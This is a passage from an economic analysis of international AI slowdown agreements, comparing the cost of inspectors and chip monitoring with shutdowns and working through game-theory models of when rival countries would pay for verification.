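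Once countries have decided on a halt, monitoring data centres is far cheaper than switching everything off. Inspectors at 1,400 data centres would cost $7 billion. A shutdown would idle the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, which would earn their owners about $245 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output, if rented out at $2 an hour for 70% of the time. The chips are probably worth much more than that to the people who use them. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues' equations, AI frozen at its mid-2026 abilities would still raise output by about 3.4% by 2030, or about $4 trillion a year for the whole world.

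However, *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring. Until better tools exist, the treaty would need inspectors on site all the time, or the chips would have to stay off. Keeping every chip off for a month would cost owners about $20 billion in rent, enough to pay for nearly three years of on-site inspectors.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could monitor AI companies now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read their messages, code, work logs and computing records. Placing 100 inspectors in each of 20 companies, at $250,000 per inspector a year, would cost $500 million a year. Governments would also have to track chips to make sure nobody was running a hidden project.

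The greater loss would be secrecy, because a rival country's inspectors would see nearly everything a company knows. AI Frontiers replies that governments can already steal much of this information. But a company can improve its defences against theft, whereas it would have to let inspectors in.

Keeping chips on will also become harder to justify if existing models can do dangerous work. Inspectors can detect a new training run more easily than a finished model's work on designing a better one. In August 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* did not consider this an obvious danger, but warned that advances in AI could make verification more expensive or even impossible. In July 2026, AI developers called for tools to verify a slowdown, which suggests that the danger may now be closer.

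### If the alternative is no agreement

Monitoring saves the cost of a shutdown only if countries would otherwise choose one, and they might keep training instead. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. If other leaders think the same way, the chips would stay on even without monitoring, so monitoring would not save the cost of a shutdown.

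Monitoring could make costly limits more likely, as some of its supporters hope. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether countries can verify it. IFP wants the United States and China to prepare verification measures now, to create "option value" for later cooperation. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and build up to a halt in stages. AI Frontiers expects that once inspectors were inside AI companies, governments could use them to enforce many limits, including on how long AI agents may work unsupervised.

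*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, addresses the worry that campaigners will follow small requests with larger ones. It describes outside audits and location checks for chips as the likely next requests, and roughly estimates that they would add "maybe another 1%". That estimate may be right, but it doesn't answer a critic whose main fear is a pause.

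Whether monitoring raises or lowers the expected loss depends on how likely a shutdown is without it. In the earlier example, an agreement costs 30 of every 100 units of output with monitoring and 90 without it. If monitoring raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 30%, the expected loss is 9 units either way (10% of 90 without monitoring, 30% of 30 with it). With these numbers, monitoring lowers the expected loss unless it makes an agreement at least three times as likely. If there is no chance of an agreement without monitoring, monitoring can only add to the expected loss. These calculations leave out any safety benefits of the agreement.

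Even if no government plans a shutdown, leaders might order companies to turn off their chips after a serious accident because they had no other way to regain control. AI Frontiers argues that mild intervention early on would avoid "massive overreach later". Monitoring set up before an accident would give governments a cheaper option, but nobody knows how likely such an emergency is.

### When both sides would pay for monitoring

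In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much monitoring a pause would need and when two rival countries would stop being willing to pay for it. In the main example, one country is six months ahead of the other when AI becomes able to do the work of machine-learning engineers. Both agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly break the agreement.

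Before they pay for monitoring, the countries get these payoffs:

| What the countries do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both advance | 1.0 each |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumptions about what each country values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances secretly without being caught. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. With a successful pause, each country therefore has a 90% chance of receiving 3 (1 for survival plus half of the 4 for control), minus 0.2, which gives an expected payoff of 2.5.

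Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing; if the other advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring gives the honest country a chance to discover cheating before it loses its position. If it does, it restarts its own programme, because that raises its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. The cheating country's payoff then falls from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of discovery in time is about 32%, a cheating country can expect a payoff of 2.5 (32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2), which is no better than keeping the agreement.

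The amount of monitoring needed depends on how much time the honest country has. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so inspectors would have 12 months to find the cheating. If they had only six months, they would need twice the detection rate to have the same chance of finding it. Gan assumes that the cost rises in proportion.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. Cooperation is therefore possible only while:

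27 × 0.383 ÷ *w* ≤ 1.5

Here *w* is the number of months available to discover the cheating and respond. The 0.383 is the expected number of discoveries in that time needed for a 32% chance of at least one. The 27 is the assumed price of monitoring that averages one discovery a month. When *w* is 12, adequate monitoring costs 0.86, well below 1.5. When *w* is below 6.9, it costs more than 1.5, which is too much.

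During the pause, *w* falls because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more compute and progresses faster. The follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, even though neither side has cheated and the gap between their best models has not changed.

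| Price of monitoring | Cost of adequate monitoring at the start | How long cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0.43 | At least to month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 0.86 | To month 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 1.72 | It never starts |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Cooperation does not necessarily fail at that point.

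Other changes matter about as much as the price. If the honest country needs two months to restart its programme, the baseline date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, cooperation can't start at the baseline price but can at half of it. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation can last to month 25.5.

These results are a reason to invest in cheaper monitoring, since its price can determine whether countries can agree at all. But the dates are not forecasts, because the price of monitoring is an assumption and, as Gan writes, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Both countries could still race even when cooperation would be worthwhile.

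The assumed price of monitoring may be much too high in money terms. In the baseline example, adequate monitoring costs 0.86 at the start, more than the 0.6 that each country saves by not developing AI. But in the dollar estimates, a 10% cut in the four largest companies' investment for 2026 would save $74 billion, about ten times the cost of resident inspectors.

More seriously, the price covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the danger of revealing military secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If each country counted that danger as a loss of 0.7, the total cost of monitoring at the start would be 1.56, and neither would sign.

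Gan's standard for adequate monitoring is also low. Monitoring that meets it would make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments might reject that risk. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Of the 1.5 gained from cooperation, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 10% whatever the countries did, the gain would be only 0.6, and by the same equations, adequate monitoring would cost about 2.5. A government that regards AI as a normal technology would have no reason to pay for this kind of agreement, even if it trusted the inspectors.

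### Less wasteful racing

Supporters also claim several economic benefits that don't depend on avoiding a shutdown. The best supported is reopened chip trade, with a market figure of perhaps $25 billion a year for Nvidia.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on an investor's blog, argues that a joint slowdown would benefit every AI company. Businesses are years away from using everything current models can do, but no company dares to stop building. A negotiated slowdown would end what the post calls "a capital-destroying race" and let revenue catch up. The post does not estimate the saving and accepts that share prices would probably fall.

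The world spends about $1 trillion a year on data centres. The leading developers use less than half of AI compute, and a company at full speed puts about 64% of its compute into making models more capable. As a rough upper limit, about $320 billion a year of the spending therefore supports that research. If half of the research duplicated rivals' work, the waste would be at most about $160 billion a year, or 0.13% of world output. The saving would come only after the initial slump in orders, as workers and materials moved to other uses.

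Some of the spending may be wasteful. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' investment as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't build may lose customers to one that does. Such investment can destroy value if the new data centres earn too little. But Dasdan (2025) cautions in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that duplicated research alone does not show that coordination would make everyone better off.

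*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a more exact test, in which a company invests too much in better AI if the profit it takes from rivals is larger than the benefit customers get for free. Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 billion, including $6 billion taken from rivals, and gives customers another $8 billion of value for free. Society gains $12 billion, which is more than the developer earns, so the developer has too little reason to invest. If customers got only $3 billion for free, society would gain $7 billion and the developer would have too much reason to invest. Under the paper's simplest assumptions about prices, companies invest too little. The calculation leaves out the risk of accidents, but it is a good reason not to treat all competition as waste.

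Monitoring alone might not slow the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common limit on research set to maximise their joint payoff. Audits like those in the White House accord don't slow the companies in this model, because each still gains as much from being first. Any saving from slowing the race would therefore come from the limit. The model leaves out the benefits to customers, so it cannot show that taking 69 months would be better for the economy.

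*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy an AI that can do any mental work. A disaster would hurt both equally, whichever caused it, so waiting doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes. As a result, the size of the disaster has no effect on the race in the model. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80% chance of going safely, and a disaster would cost each country 10. Racing countries would deploy as soon as the prize was worth 1.25, although they would do better together by waiting until it was worth 6.25.

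With reliable monitoring, each country could see that its rival was still far from finishing, and both could then take more care. Near the end of the race, however, a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, promising the loser 40% of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early. Tan analyzes incentives and doesn't estimate how much money monitoring would save.

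### Fewer accidents and safer data centres

Gan's model of racing companies includes accident figures only for catastrophes. In the model, the common limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, and nearly all of the reduction comes from slower research. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses as an illustration. Any such reduction could be worth far more than the cost of monitoring, but monitoring can be credited with part of that benefit only if it makes a limit possible.

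Smaller accidents could also justify some spending on monitoring. Resident inspectors and a 1% increase in the four large companies' investment costs would total about $14 billion a year. A 2% annual chance of an AI accident that cost 1% of world output would mean an expected loss of $24 billion a year. Monitoring would have to prevent about 60% of that loss to pay for itself. A register of chips could not do that, because it doesn't show whether a model is safe. Closer monitoring might help by supporting other rules. For example, Tan suggests that developers put up a large deposit and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate, which would work only if someone could check for such deployments.

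Even less evidence supports the claimed security benefits. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for more research on verification, suggests that verification technology could let countries safely use foreign computing power in critical infrastructure such as power grids. If a country moved $10 billion a year of sensitive computing to foreign data centres that charged 20% less, it would save $2 billion a year. But customers already pay for chips that encrypt their data, so some of that computing could move without international monitoring.
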